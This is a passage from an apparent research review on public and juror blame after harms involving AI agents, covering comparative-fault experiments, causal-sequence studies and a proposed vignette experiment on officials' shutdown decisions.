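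The cliffs rarely changed the jurors' findings. Jurors who learned about a cliff crossed the relevant threshold in 10 of 258 cases, nine times in the victim's favour, while the comparison group crossed it in 3 of 131. Across all four rules, learning about a cliff increased the share of findings on the victim's side by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). The effect was not statistically significant for any single rule.

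When jurors did cross a threshold, the awards could change a lot. One juror reduced a victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave much the same explanation as before. For a $100,000 loss, that one point would raise the award from nothing to $51,000. Another juror raised a company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, which would increase the most it could owe from $10,000 to $95,000. This juror now assumed that the company had led the user to believe the data would be safe, which was not in the story. None of the jurors who explained a crossing mentioned the money.

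The experiment was a weak test of contributory negligence because few jurors began near the threshold at which a victim loses all compensation. Only 23% of the relevant cases started with a victim's share between 1% and 20%. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Best and Donohue's study of real verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to give victims more than half the fault in states where doing so would bar compensation. That study could not prove that the rule caused the difference, but jurors may care more about the money when a real person will receive it.

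Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI. If a careless user could not pay, the victim could recover the user's share from a careless company. This would not help when jurors shift blame to the victim, who was the only party to gain blame from the leakage in 23 of the paper's 97 cases. It also would not by itself make a developer pay the share that a jury assigned to officials.

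### People who act after the first wrong

Carro and Lagnado review several experiments on sequences in which one person acts after another. People usually see an act closer to the harm as more of a cause than an earlier one. Cheung and colleagues (2024) found this when one person told another to do something wrong and the other did it. But Reuter and colleagues (2014) found that being closer made almost no difference if the first person had broken a norm and the later person had not. Lagnado and Channon (2008) found that people give higher ratings for cause and blame when someone acted intentionally or could have foreseen the harm.

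These findings suggest that people would be lenient towards the missile crew in the invented case. The crew acted last, but it did not mean to kill passengers and broke no norm if the forgery was perfect. It is harder to predict how people would judge the officials who cut the power. They did not want patients to die, but they could have foreseen the deaths, and forgetting the generators was their own failure. The officers who bombed the data centre knew there were people inside, so only their reason for acting separates them from ordinary wrongdoers.

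That reason is missing from the experiments on sequences. In Carro and Lagnado's third study, Brown acts after the AI, but he carries out its request and commits a crime for money. We can learn little from his blame rating of 94 about an official who is trying to stop an AI. In Cheung and colleagues' stories, too, the second person does what the first one wants.

Malle and colleagues' missile dilemma comes closer to a response death, since the decision-maker endangers a child to prevent an attack. But the attackers are human terrorists, and AI appears only as a possible decision-maker. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* describes an experiment in which military cadets played drone operators and weighed an attack against the risk to bystanders. The experiment examined how an AI's behaviour affected the cadets' decisions and sense of control, rather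 than how the public would judge them. No published experiment seems to combine an attack by AI with a deadly human response.

### From a rating to a verdict

The existing studies are also an imperfect guide to real verdicts because their stories are short and leave no doubt about what happened. Carro and Lagnado's participants, for example, read that investigations had "confirmed" what the AI did. After a real crisis, the public might wait months for reliable facts and hear several versions in the meantime. People who have heard for six weeks that the officer panicked may be slower to excuse her than people who read from the start that a radar track was forged.

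Participants also have very little at stake. Carro and Lagnado paid them £0.75 to £0.90 for a few minutes' work, and nobody in their stories was hurt. The mock jurors spent a median of 48 minutes, but their decisions didn't deprive any real victim of compensation. People who had lost relatives in a shutdown might judge officials far more harshly, while those who believed the shutdown had saved them might refuse to blame anyone.

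A blame rating also lacks the fixed meaning of a verdict, so a rating of 45 doesn't show whether a participant would convict. An average can hide disagreement. If half the participants rate an official at 10 and the other half at 90, the average is 50, though nobody chose that rating. Jurors have to reach a decision together after hearing witnesses and lawyers, but none of the experiments described here included a discussion.

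Discussion could make biases larger or smaller. Franklin and colleagues expect press coverage and social influence to magnify a small tendency to blame machines. Awad and colleagues worry instead that juries will be too lenient towards machines that share control with people, and suggest that national safety rules may be necessary. Both predictions are plausible, but they extrapolate from participants who read a story alone.

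### An experiment on response deaths

Researchers could test the missing case with a story based on the invented shutdown, leaving out the airliner and the strike. In the story, the attack would kill 30 people and the power cut would kill 120. Participants would learn that experts had expected 500 deaths if the power stayed on.

The story would need eight versions. The danger would come from AI agents whose developer had tested them carefully, AI agents whose developer had skipped its tests, human hackers, or a solar storm that threatened the grid. In each case, the officials would either deliver all the generators they could find or forget about them. The number of deaths would stay the same, so any difference in blame would come from how people had behaved. Participants would rate the source of the danger, the officials and any developer separately, then divide the fault in percentages.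 Only half of those who read about AI agents would be able to assign the agents a share.

Earlier findings suggest several explanations for how people assign blame, and each predicts a different pattern:

| If people judge mainly by | Careful officials | Careless officials | AI agents compared with hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted closest to the deaths | High ratings | High ratings | No difference |
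| Who broke a norm | Low ratings | High ratings | No difference |
| Which humans were involved | Higher ratings after an AI attack than after hacking | The same pattern | Agents rated lower, officials and developer higher |
| Who shared in the error, as with the two drivers | Low ratings | High ratings | Agents rated lower only if the officials were careless |
| Who had control | Low ratings if they had no real alternative | High ratings | Even a careful developer gets a high rating |

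If ratings vary about as much as Carro and Lagnado's, with a standard deviation of roughly 30, each version would need about 140 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Researchers would need about 280 people per version, or 2,240 across eight versions, to test whether carelessness adds 10 points more to the officials' blame after an AI attack than after hacking. That is many more than in the 2026 studies but affordable for an online experiment. Some participants could then discuss the case in groups of six and agree on percentages, which would show how far their private ratings predicted a joint decision.

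A second story could describe the airliner. The false track on the officer's screen would come from AI agents, human hackers or an ordinary equipment fault, and she would either have time to check it or not. If participants gave her much of the blame even when she had no time, they would be treating her as a moral crumple zone. Researchers could also show some participants only the officer's screen and tell others from the start that the aircraft was an airliner, to see whether knowing the truth made them judge her more harshly.

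The most useful addition might be a version of the shutdown story in which the officials leave the power on, and the agents kill 500 people while the officials kill nobody. Participants would compare these officials with careful ones whose shutdown kept the total deaths to 150. If participants put less blame on the officials who waited than on those who acted, that would be evidence that public blame gives officials a reason to wait.
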